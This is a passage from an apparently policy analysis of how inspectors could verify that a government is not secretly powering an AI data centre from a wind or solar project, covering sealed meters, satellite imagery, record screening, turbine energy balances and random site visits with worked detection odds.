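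The drawback is that the verifier would have to trust data from the government under suspicion. Sealed meters would address this only if they measured the turbines themselves, because a meter at the substation would miss a cable that branched off before it. Metering every turbine in the province would cost less than a sixth of the yearly cost of a single 100 MW AI site. The host's fear that the meters contain hidden transmitters is harder to settle. The two sides could design the meters together and build more than they need, and each could then take some apart at random before installation.

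Spot checks have a precedent in New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, which allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections on request have a less encouraging precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory but allows the host to cover up equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Accusing another government is politically damaging, and the accuser looks foolish if the search finds nothing. Random visits avoid these problems because they require no accusation.

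### Choosing which plants to inspect in one province

Suppose one of the 150 projects secretly supplies a 20 MW data centre, which uses batteries to consume nearly all of the project's average surplus. Visiting every project once would cost $15 million and take a long time, so the verifier could narrow the search in stages.

The verifier compares the official register of plants with a map made from satellite images. Any wind or solar farm that is on the map but not in the register needs an explanation. The verifier lists approved direct-connection projects separately and checks their meters against the users named in their files.

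The verifier screens each remaining project's records for curtailment that the grid does not seem to have needed, turbines that kept running while the farm was under orders to cut its output, and batteries that charged without returning much power. Suppose this screen catches the guilty project 70% of the time but flags 20% of the innocent ones.

**A verifier could look at images of the area around each project.** The Federation of American Scientists gives a lowest price of about $15 per square kilometre for commercial imagery. At that price, photographing everything within 10 km of all 150 projects would cost about $700,000, or less if the areas overlapped. Sharper images cost more. Suppose a search of the images for cooling equipment, unexplained transformers and new buildings flags a project with a hidden data centre 60% of the time and wrongly flags 10% of the other projects.

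The verifier asks for the flagged projects' turbine logs and calculates an energy balance for each, much as nuclear inspectors do for nuclear material. Suppose this check identifies the project secretly powering a data centre 90% of the time, allowing for some falsified logs, and wrongly implicates 5% of the other flagged projects.

The result depends heavily on how the verifier combines the records and the images. If their mistakes are independent:

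| Projects that go on to the energy-balance check | Innocent projects checked | Innocent projects flagged after the check | Chance of flagging the guilty project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those flagged by both records and images | 3 | 0.15 | 38% |
| Those flagged by either | 42 | 2 | 79% |

The verifier should follow up either warning, because requiring both would more than halve the chance of finding the site. Checking 42 sets of logs is much cheaper than visiting 42 plants, and following up either warning leaves about three projects to visit.

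The verifier should also visit perhaps five other projects, chosen at random. If the screening missed the guilty project, these visits would have only about a 3% chance of finding it in any one year. They are still worthwhile because they test the assumed error rates and stop the state from learning that a certain kind of record guarantees no visit.

At each plant, inspectors would start with the wiring diagram from the owner's application for a grid connection. They would follow every cable leaving the busbars and ask to enter any connected building that was not on the diagram. They would also read the running totals on a sample of turbines and compare them with the logs. Inspectors should give short notice, but it could be longer than a few hours. Staff could disconnect a private line in seconds, but removing 20 MW of servers, their cooling equipment and the buried cables would take much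 longer and could show up in satellite images.
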